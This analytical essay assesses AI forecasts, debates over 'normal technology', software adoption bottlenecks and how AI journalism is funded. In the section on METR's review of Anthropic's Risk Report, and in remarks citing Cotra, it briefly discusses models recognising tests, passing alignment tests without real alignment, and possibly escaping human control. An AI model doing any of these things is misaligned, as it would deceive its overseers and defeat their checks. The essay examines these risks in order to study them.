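The overall figure covers predictions that varied widely in accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

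Lifland and Kokotajlo helped to write the scenario, so they were assessing their own predictions. In their favour, they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and chose the less flattering of two averages. Averaging the predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% in February, but they thought averaging by category was a better indicator.

Many critics read *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) as predicting that superhuman AI would probably exist by 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was the single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably happen after 2029. Progress at 75% of the story's pace is therefore less of a failure than it sounds,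 since they expected reality to lag behind the story, although the story reached far more people than the median dates did.

Their forecasts have since changed with the evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after unexpectedly fast progress in coding. In August, their timelines shortened only slightly (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

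The largest change came in November, after METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculate that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the original scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They count AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

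Eleven days later the technology writer Ramez Naam published the best counter-evidence so far, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). It compared the task lengths that METR and *AI 2027* use to track progress with data on the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google. The task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time was more than 110 times as great in *AI 2027*'s projection as at either company. Extending METR's trend to September gives about 27 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

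Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can grade, while real research is messy. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that convert test scores directly into automated research. But the 80% threshold may make performance on real work look worse than it is. If one real task in five is impossible or badly described, no system can succeed 80% of the time, even on very short tasks. Naam responds to this objection and to the suggestion that Anthropic is far ahead. However, his comparison uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so METR could be right about Anthropic while he is right about the other two companies.

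### What most forecasters expected

At the end of 2024, a survey asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared the answers of 421 participants with what happened. Most participants had some experience in AI, and three-quarters gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The results therefore partly show how well people who take the risk-focused view seriously forecast AI progress.

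| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
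| Americans who call computers or technological advance the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks and reasonably close on two more. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

They were much less accurate about the world outside the tests. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but even tripling the correct figure would have produced only $19.2 billion. They also greatly overestimated how worried ordinary Americans would become about technology.

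Forecasts for 2026 turned out to be too cautious. In August 2025 Todd joined a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public answering the same questions. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panellists expected. AI had scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but they passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* projected annualised revenue of only $38 billion for its leading company in September, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

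Todd gives two explanations for his mistakes. He thought the faster progress since 2024 might slow to the older trend, and it didn't. He also misread gains on low scores. If a model's score has doubled from 2% to 4%, a similar improvement later may take it from 10% to 20%, not just to 12%.

People who study AI progress for a living made similar errors. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The figure was then about five hours. Within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to more than 100 hours, but warned that METR's tests had too few long tasks to measure such a system well.

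The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's proof of one, Navier–Stokes, came in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which scores about 0.86. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the advance, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy" in 2025.

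Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. An extremely capable system can exist for some time before most employers change how they work. Todd himself expects AI to be very powerful soon, and most of the questions he discusses concern tests, mathematics or revenue, where progress was fast. Still, every panellist answered the same questions, so he could not have created the surprise just by choosing whom to quote.

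The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups on the panel raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026.

### Why published predictions often expect too much

Taylor reached the opposite conclusion from Todd. Every year she collects predictions from posts and interviews. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that she graded, nine overestimated AI. One person predicted that an AI system called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, but the best result was 37.2%.

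The likely reason, as Taylor says herself, is that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. Suppose 100 people guess when AI will pass a certain test, which it does after two years. Most guess three years or more, so the group as a whole is too cautious. Ten expect it within a year, and they publish their predictions because the news would be exciting. The other 90 publish nothing. A year later, a reviewer who collects published predictions will find ten, all too optimistic.

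Surveys avoid this problem by asking everyone the same questions, but their organisers still have to choose the questions. Open Philanthropy analysed an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. A survey that asks mostly about benchmarks will therefore tend to make forecasters look too cautious.

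The date of the review also matters. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt observed in August 2025 that the very rapid progress he had thought possible that year had not appeared. The length of software tasks that AI could handle was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days but without any sudden jump. Todd wrote 14 months later, after several more doublings.

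A prediction that is too early can also score better than a cautious one. In 2024 the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so he scores 0.36. He was still much closer about what was possible than Todd, whose 7% for 2027 scores more than twice as badly even though he had allowed two more years.

### Crashes and catastrophes

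Some risk-focused forecasts describe steps on the way to disaster, so people can grade them now. In 2025 Miles Brundage, who researches AI policy, wrote that AI capable of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths seemed likely to arrive that year. Taylor graded this "likely false" because she saw no strong sign of it. But the same year OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. The median participant in Epoch AI's survey had given that change a 30% chance. Under OpenAI's rules, a high rating can mean that a model gives meaningful help to someone with only basic training. No incident on the scale Brundage described followed, but he may deserve partial credit because he had predicted a capability rather than an incident.

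Forecasts of a crash became harder to judge in November 2026. On 5 November, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell more than 3% (Associated Press, *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, 2026). The same day, Marcus wrote in *Marcus on AI* that the bubble "may finally have popped". Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (2026), reports that on 23 November the market had its best day since April 2025 but was still $5 trillion below its peak.

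The AI researcher François Chollet suggested in 2025 that the bubble would burst in 2026. He did not specify how far prices would have to fall or for how long, and whether he was right depends on both. If the market recovers in the spring, people will probably remember his forecast as wrong.

The lack of a crash so far also counts only slightly against someone who thought one was moderately likely. If the chance is 20% a year, two years will pass without a crash 64% of the time. The same two years count heavily against a writer who twice claimed to be 90% sure of a crash within 12 months.

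Survival is even weaker evidence about extinction. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is a little over 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. After one safe year, a 1% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a 0.01% forecast gets almost exactly zero, which is a tiny difference. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

Forecasters' records on smaller questions have so far given little help in judging such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 2022 tournament's 38 settled questions with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. More of the questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.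 The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

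## Is there a realist position, or only a midpoint?

By late 2026 AI systems had helped to prove some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, yet employment and economic output had barely changed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain this by separating what AI can do from how fast people reorganise their work around it. The philosopher Dan Williams also accepts that AI is improving rapidly, but he doubts it will transform the world as quickly or completely as many AI researchers expect. Both views fall between boosterism and dismissal, so a critic can reasonably ask whether they follow from the evidence or were chosen only because they are in the middle.

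### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to reject an idea they find in both utopian and dystopian writing, that AI is something like "a separate species". The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

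Their argument about speed has four stages, which Narayanan (2026) illustrated with programming in a July conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* Models gain new abilities, companies turn those abilities into products such as coding agents, and early users find out what the products are good for. Finally, organisations change their jobs, training and rules to suit the technology, which takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing their steam boilers with electric generators, which didn't work. They took about 40 years to learn to send power wherever they wanted it and to arrange the whole factory around an assembly line. Narayanan thinks even software companies have hardly begun the equivalent change.

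He also thinks that people who are slow to adopt AI may know something its makers don't. Their most common complaint is that it is unreliable, and benchmarks tend not to show this. Suppose two agents each score 70%. One always succeeds at the same 70 tasks out of 100, so a company can safely use it for those. The other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, so its chance of completing ten in a row is less than 3%. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points.

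Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the latest statement of the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation on 10 November. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but say that people and organisations will set the pace of change. They chart responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many AI executives score high only on potential, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Others score high only on obstacles because they treat existing professions and rules as fixed.

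Kapoor and colleagues want to score high on both. When an enthusiast says AI will soon cure nearly every disease, a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic, but also ask how regulators could make trials faster.

Narayanan says this account holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. But he also says that nothing an AI company does in a laboratory could put everyone out of work. In his view, self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are four different achievements, and none guarantees another. A system might build its own successor just by testing thousands of small adjustments, which is far less impressive than replacing the world's AI researchers. This is a good reason not to read too much into a single announcement. But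 if he rules out every laboratory result in advance, it is hard to tell what he would accept as a discontinuity.

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and do it better. People's answer to that question determines whether they find it obvious that no jobs will be left or obvious that some will. theahura sees no reason to expect a limit, because a company can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and then train a model on the recordings.

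Narayanan's keynote suggests two answers. One is that many tasks have limits no intelligence can overcome. For example, chaos prevents precise weather forecasts a year ahead. This doesn't help much, since a machine can replace a human forecaster without overcoming those limits. His other answer is that a world where AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI had good goals, so people should use law and politics to prevent it. This is more persuasive, but it is a proposal rather than a forecast. The slow transition he describes depends partly on governments and employers choosing to keep people in charge.

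Other critics object to the label "normal technology". The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, a wish the writer admits to sharing. From the opposite side, the education critic Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, resists calling AI normal. How long organisations take to change does not depend on what people wish were true or on what AI is called.

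### Responsible scepticism

Some people believe that self-improving AI will soon lead to superintelligence, which will then transform the world almost at once, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams calls this view the "superintelligence perspective". He disputes the speed and scale of the change but agrees about its direction.

Williams calls his own view responsible scepticism. A responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss current models as fancy autocomplete, deny that AI can do things it plainly does, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. This rules out much of the technical case in dismissive coverage. Williams gives Steven Pinker, Sébastien Krier and Narayanan as examples of responsible sceptics, though Narayanan said in his keynote that he and Kapoor are "not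 AI skeptics".

Williams's demand for extraordinary evidence implies a low starting estimate for the superintelligence perspective, but a low estimate can rise quickly. Someone who gives the perspective a 2% chance should raise that to about 17% after seeing evidence that is ten times as likely if it is true as if it is false. But most of the surprises of 2025 and 2026 concerned what AI can do, and they are weaker evidence about how fast the rest of society will change.

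| Question | Superintelligence perspective | Responsible scepticism | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI keep improving? | Yes, and dramatically faster once it automates AI research | Yes, but more slowly and unevenly than believers expect | Yes, especially at tasks with answers that a machine can check |
| When will it transform society? | Very soon after superintelligence arrives | More gradually | Over decades |
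| Could a laboratory breakthrough be enough? | Yes | Possibly, since no sceptical argument is decisive | No |

The last row has the largest practical consequences. Williams thinks the chance that the believers are right "should weigh heavily on collective decision making", for much the same reason that Price gives for taking small risks of catastrophe seriously. Kapoor and colleagues prefer a wide range of defences, of which alignment, or giving AI the goals its makers intend, is only one. They think society has most neglected resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover. A government could follow both approaches, but it would have to decide how much to spend preparing for a sudden change that Narayanan considers very unlikely.

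### Does slow adoption really hold AI back?

Programming is a good test of the adoption argument because programmers took up AI agents early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Narayanan's keynote offers an explanation. He divides software work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for it. AI mostly speeds up the code, which was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. If the rest takes as long as before, a simple formula gives the effect on output:

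output compared with before = 1 ÷ (share of other work + share of coding ÷ speed-up in coding)

If the 180% increase were the speed-up in coding, coding would be 2.8 times as fast and output would be 1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/3 ÷ 2.8), or about 1.27 times its old level. That 27% increase is very close to the 30% that Demirer and his colleagues found.

| Speed of coding | Speed of other work | Output compared with before |
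|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | Unchanged | 1.27 times |
| Instant | Unchanged | 1.5 times |
| 2.8 times | Doubled | 2.2 times |
| Instant | Doubled | 3 times |

The close match is partly luck. The one-third share is a rough guess, 180% is the top of a range, and coding activity is not the same as speed, since AI may lead people to start projects they never finish. But the gap is about the size we would expect if other work were holding programmers back. The argument could fail if AI also sped up that other work. The table shows that instant coding alone adds only 50% to output, while instant coding and doubling the speed of everything else would triple it. The study is evidence that the bottleneck exists now, but it doesn't show that it will last for decades.

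*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect at a later stage of the work. The study followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, did double for each developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This counts against the common claim that AI only helps programmers produce bad code faster. It also suggests that an organisation can change quickly if its managers insist.

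This result calls for caution because developers who have to double a number can divide their work into smaller pieces, and a firm reverses only the mistakes it notices. If it reverses the same share of twice as many changes, it also has twice as many mistakes to deal with. The two studies are compatible because developers submit pull requests after writing code but before releasing it. A company could double its pull requests and still release only slightly more software.

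The historian Lee Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype", also finds adoption outside programming fairly ordinary. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), he writes that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". But Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, which is not normal for a company of its size. Narayanan could answer that buying a product belongs to the early stages and that only the last stage takes decades. His theory allows for this, but then rapid sales can never be evidence against it.

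The adoption argument would matter much less if AI began to do AI research by itself. Narayanan's team is testing whether it can by giving agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers have solved but not yet published. Those researchers then judge the results. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. Reviewers also reject many papers by people, so it would help to know how the agents compare with an ordinary doctoral student.

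METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is compatible with those rejections, because an AI system can save researchers a great deal of time without being able to choose a good problem or write an acceptable paper. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) makes it sound as if an AI takeoff has begun at the company. The finding does make a discontinuity more likely than it seemed a year ago, but the speedup isn't one yet.

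### Objections to the middle

The truth often doesn't lie between two extremes. For example, researchers' median forecast for AI solving a Millennium-level problem was about 2054. A writer who split the difference between that and an enthusiast's guess of 2027 would have said 2040. AI solved one in 2026, earlier than either date.

Averaging can also misrepresent what a person believes. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to transform the economy in five years or in 45. The average is 25 years, which the person thinks is wrong. A government that planned for the average would be 20 years late in one case and 20 years early in the other.

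Some readers welcome the normal-technology view as a midpoint. The economist Batabyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found it refreshing after the "polar extremes" of immortality and dystopia. But that relief is not evidence that the view is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor reached their position by studying earlier technologies rather than by averaging other people's opinions, and it could be wrong for reasons unrelated to where it falls between the extremes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) includes a section on why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between their view and *AI 2027*.

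A related mistake is false balance, which means giving two claims equal standing when the evidence for them is unequal. An article on the Riemann proof would mislead readers if it gave someone who insists that AI can only copy as much weight as the people who checked the proof. Sometimes, though, the evidence is too thin to favour either side. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether more powerful systems would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

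A writer can avoid false balance by judging individual claims instead of weighing one camp against another. Zitron was wrong that AI had stopped improving, but his concerns about the industry's debts and its reliance on a few buyers are still worth worrying about. Treating him as simply right or wrong would miss one of these points. Judging claims this way is much harder than quoting one person from each side, because the writer must know enough to assess each one.

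Another objection is that everyone claims to be a realist. The Carnegie Endowment presented Kapoor's view as a "realist's guide", but people who expect superintelligence within a few years also think they are being realistic. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that contradictory worldviews can "each seem tautological to those who subscribe to them". The chart with two axes has the same weakness, because everyone claims to take both sides seriously. An executive who expects superintelligence to remove the obstacles could say that he has considered them carefully and disagrees about how strong they are.

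The objection is right about the label, but it doesn't show that the positions are equal. Readers can ignore what people call themselves and compare what those people commit to, such as a date, a probability or a result that would change their minds.

The last objection is that a midpoint between the extremes moves whenever they do. If the lowest public estimate of a risk is 1% and the highest is 20%, the midpoint is 10.5%. If someone then puts the risk at 99%, the midpoint rises to 50%, though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

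Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that expectations about AI rose early that year, after the first models trained to reason at length, and fell again in the second half. The Metaculus forecast date for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 in about a year. A writer who kept to the middle of the debate would have sounded more excited in the spring and more doubtful in the autumn.

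Some of that movement was reasonable. People had hoped that training on mathematics and code would also make models better at messier work, such as organising an event, and it mostly didn't. Wiblin attributed more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to giving them longer to think, which is expensive to keep increasing. But he was not very confident in this explanation, because AI companies had always found something else to scale up when one method ran out. Progress in 2026 suggests he was right to be unsure.

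Other people changed their minds for worse reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. Although this brought them new supporters, they found it "strange", and asked how good anyone's evidence could have been if one product changed their view of where AI was heading. A realist should change position when the evidence changes, and the mood of the debate is very weak evidence.

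### Realism as a method

"Realism" can mean a conclusion, for example that AI will change the economy gradually. It can also mean a method, in which a writer answers the questions about capability, price, benefit and danger separately and says how confident each answer is. The method doesn't guarantee a moderate conclusion. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which few people would call moderate, but they publish their dates, grade their forecasts and revise them. A writer may also reach a moderate conclusion without using the method, only because it sounds sensible.

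METR's review of Anthropic's safety claims is an example of this method. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document on whether its own models could cause a catastrophe. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the document. Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the case could fail, such as the models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

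In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

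These findings are consistent, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is poor. But a poor argument should reassure people less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person is 90% sure the risk is low, and that a company's assessment would report "low" 95% of the time if it were. If the assessment would also report "low" 70% of the time when the risk was high, a reassuring result should raise the person's confidence only to about 92%. If it would make that mistake just 10% of the time, their confidence should rise to about 99%. This difference shows why the reviewers cared so much about whether Anthropic's methods could detect trouble.

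How long the low rating will last also depends on the reason for it. A model with good goals might stay safe as it became more capable, but one that is safe only because it is weak will become less safe as it improves, and Anthropic's models are improving quickly. "Low" was therefore a judgement about particular models in the summer of 2026 and doesn't extend to their successors.

Someone could accurately report only that METR agreed with Anthropic, or only that it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and the two reports would leave readers with opposite impressions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, put both findings in a ten-word section heading, "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", so lack of space is a weak reason for reporting just one.

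METR has treated another danger, AI automating research, in the same way. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) said Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

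The method can't make up for evidence that outsiders aren't allowed to see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. But the following month, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know how uncertain METR is but can't check whether it is uncertain enough. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while they have to rely on "opaque judgment".

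### What would a realist have to retract?

One of Narayanan's claims already needs qualifying. In July he said that LLMs seemed "nowhere close" to making the kind of surprising connections between fields that led to great human discoveries. He allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics and called his explanations hypotheses. Within four months, OpenAI's October manuscripts and the Riemann proof had provided far too many exceptions for the claim to hold in mathematics.

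His reasoning also has a flaw. He called creativity the "epitome of an unverifiable task", and expected AI to remain weak at such tasks. Nobody can score a mathematical idea for creativity, but a computer can check the proof it leads to. If training rewards correct proofs, a model may learn to produce good ideas without anyone scoring the ideas themselves. The distinction between tasks a machine can check and tasks it can't is still useful, but both kinds can require creativity.

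Narayanan's claim about decades is harder to test because nobody can confirm it before the 2040s, but evidence against it could appear much sooner. If software releases caught up with coding activity within two or three years, AI would have got past the bottleneck in the industry where it started. If agents' research papers began to satisfy expert reviewers, his exception for a discontinuity would start to matter. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat that test regularly, so critics will be able to use the results to check whether they are wrong.

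Williams would have to give up his doubts about speed if AI took over most AI research in the next few years and progress then jumped. He would have to withdraw his claim that the believers are right about the direction if AI stopped improving for a long time despite heavy investment. His concession that they may be right about everything is almost impossible to refute, because it fits a probability of 5% as well as one of 40%. The two probabilities would call for very different policies, so he should say which is closer to his view.

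METR called the risk low mainly because the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe. If a new model were capable of causing one and Anthropic's evidence were no better than in August, METR would need to change its judgement, even without a dramatic event or evidence that the new model had bad goals.

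## Can newsrooms and writers sustain realist coverage?

Some writers already produce realist coverage of AI, even when news breaks quickly, but it takes more expertise and time than most newsrooms can spare. A writer has to know enough to test a claim, hold the story long enough to test it, and have an editor or subscribers who will accept that part of the answer is unknown. The remedies people have tried help more with expertise than with time or money.

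### Why taking one side is easier

Few reporters specialise in AI. Early in 2025 Shakeel Hashim, who works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, estimated that about 20 journalists worldwide covered it full-time and roughly 100 part-time, excluding those Tarbell supports. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an essay by one of his colleagues, reports these figures. They are one person's rough estimate, and Tarbell, which raises money to train AI journalists, benefits if the shortage looks severe. The number of AI reporters has probably grown since, because newsrooms were already expanding their AI coverage.

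A reporter who can't judge a technical claim can still repeat it or scoff at it. One reader of the essay complained that too many writers do this, by reworking press releases or expressing distaste for Silicon Valley. The reader thought even an article with an extreme conclusion, such as that AI will improve explosively by 2027 or that it is just fancy autocomplete, could be excellent if it gave reasons.

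The speed of AI development makes this worse. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the journalism professor Marisa Porto says that reporters rarely go back to find out whether a product worked or whether anyone adopted it, because they have moved on to the next release. With AI, the company may also have replaced the product by then. At the pace of progress METR has measured, a reporter who spends three or four months testing a model will describe one that newer models have already surpassed. The test is still useful to people using the older model, but it no longer shows what the newest models can do.

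Financial pressure also encourages quick, confident articles. In 2023 the technology reporter Paris Martineau blamed "breathless" coverage on falling advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the need for search traffic, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*. A newsletter writer needs far fewer readers but has to keep them. Suppose 2,000 people pay $100 a year to read that AI is a fraud. If one in ten cancels when the writer admits that a model has done something remarkable, the writer loses $20,000 a year. A writer whose subscribers expect catastrophe or riches has the same problem. Subscriptions can also reward accuracy, since investors who subscribe for accurate forecasts will leave a writer who keeps getting them wrong.

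AI companies control access to their unreleased models, and some also pay news organisations. Axios discloses in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) that OpenAI helps fund its expansion into several cities and can use part of its archive, and that Axios keeps its editorial independence. Other publishers, including the *New York Times*, are suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives them a financial interest opposed to the company's.

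### Who pays for specialists?

The Tarbell Center addresses the shortage of expertise with a one-year programme. Its *Fellowship* describes three months of training in AI and journalism, then nine months in a newsroom such as *TIME*, CBS News or *MIT Technology Review*. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, the organisation also pledged in October 2026 to give $10 million in grants by the end of 2027, and the first, worth $480,000, went to an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, whose essay started the quarrel of December 2024.

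Most of Tarbell's own funding comes from donors who worry about the risks of advanced AI. The grants database behind Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists $26.0 million from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of it, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the donors Weiss-Blatt names, gave 8%.

In 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its opponents, including the Future of Life Institute. According to Roush (2025), *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*, OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell paid the reporter and that the institute helped fund Tarbell. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that accelerationists and their allies think newsrooms are accepting free labour in return for slanted coverage. Semafor itself took on a Tarbell fellow, but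 ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

Tarbell replies that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. Its director, Cillian Crosson, told the Washington Examiner that it "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors". It says it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* also notes that NBC disclosed the institute's funding in the article.

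This is a good answer to the charge that donors edit stories, but donors can influence coverage without seeing a draft. If they pay for ten reporters to cover advanced AI and none to cover the software that screens welfare claims, the public will read more about the first subject. The choice of fellows could have a similar effect. *The Case for Journalism on AI* originally criticized the press for treating talk of AGI as marketing hype. A reader objected that doubt about rapid progress is legitimate, and the writer, speaking personally and not for Tarbell, called this "really fair pushback".

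OpenAI's complaint also focused on a minor donor. The Future of Life Institute's $150,000 is about 0.6% of the money in the database, though its share may have been larger in 2025. Coefficient Giving could influence Tarbell far more, because Tarbell could not easily replace its money.

Researchers could test for bias by removing the names from fellows' articles and comparing them with those of colleagues at the same outlets, also unnamed. If the fellows wrote about extinction more often but just as accurately, donors would have changed the agenda without lowering the quality. The available evidence of success is much weaker. Respected newsrooms keep accepting fellows, which suggests that editors find them useful, but the fellows also come with outside funding. In a 2025 review for potential donors, Mowshowitz wrote that Tarbell had sponsored at least one person who went on to do good work,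 but he wasn't sure the field needed more money.

Other funders have views too. Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* announces grants of up to $25,000 each for nine journalists investigating how AI affects people now. It accuses large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Readers are probably better off if both organisations fund reporters than if only one does, as long as every article names its funder.

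### Newsletters, forecast logs and house rules

Specialist newsletters can combine expertise with speed. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The next day the cryptographer Matthew Green published an assessment of more than 2,000 words, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). Few general reporters could have done that in a week. But anyone can start a newsletter, and subscribers may not know enough to tell an expert from a confident amateur.

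Forecast logs help readers judge a writer's record. Anyone can check *AI 2027* against its authors' spreadsheet, but Luu had to piece together Zitron's predictions from old posts. Writers with the worst records have the least reason to keep a log, so editors would probably have to require one. A newsroom could also set a date to revisit each major claim, which would produce the follow-up reporting that Porto finds lacking.

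Corrections are less suited to AI news because an accurate article can become misleading within days. A newsroom that corrects only what was wrong at publication will leave such an article online unchanged. A dated update at the top would help readers more.

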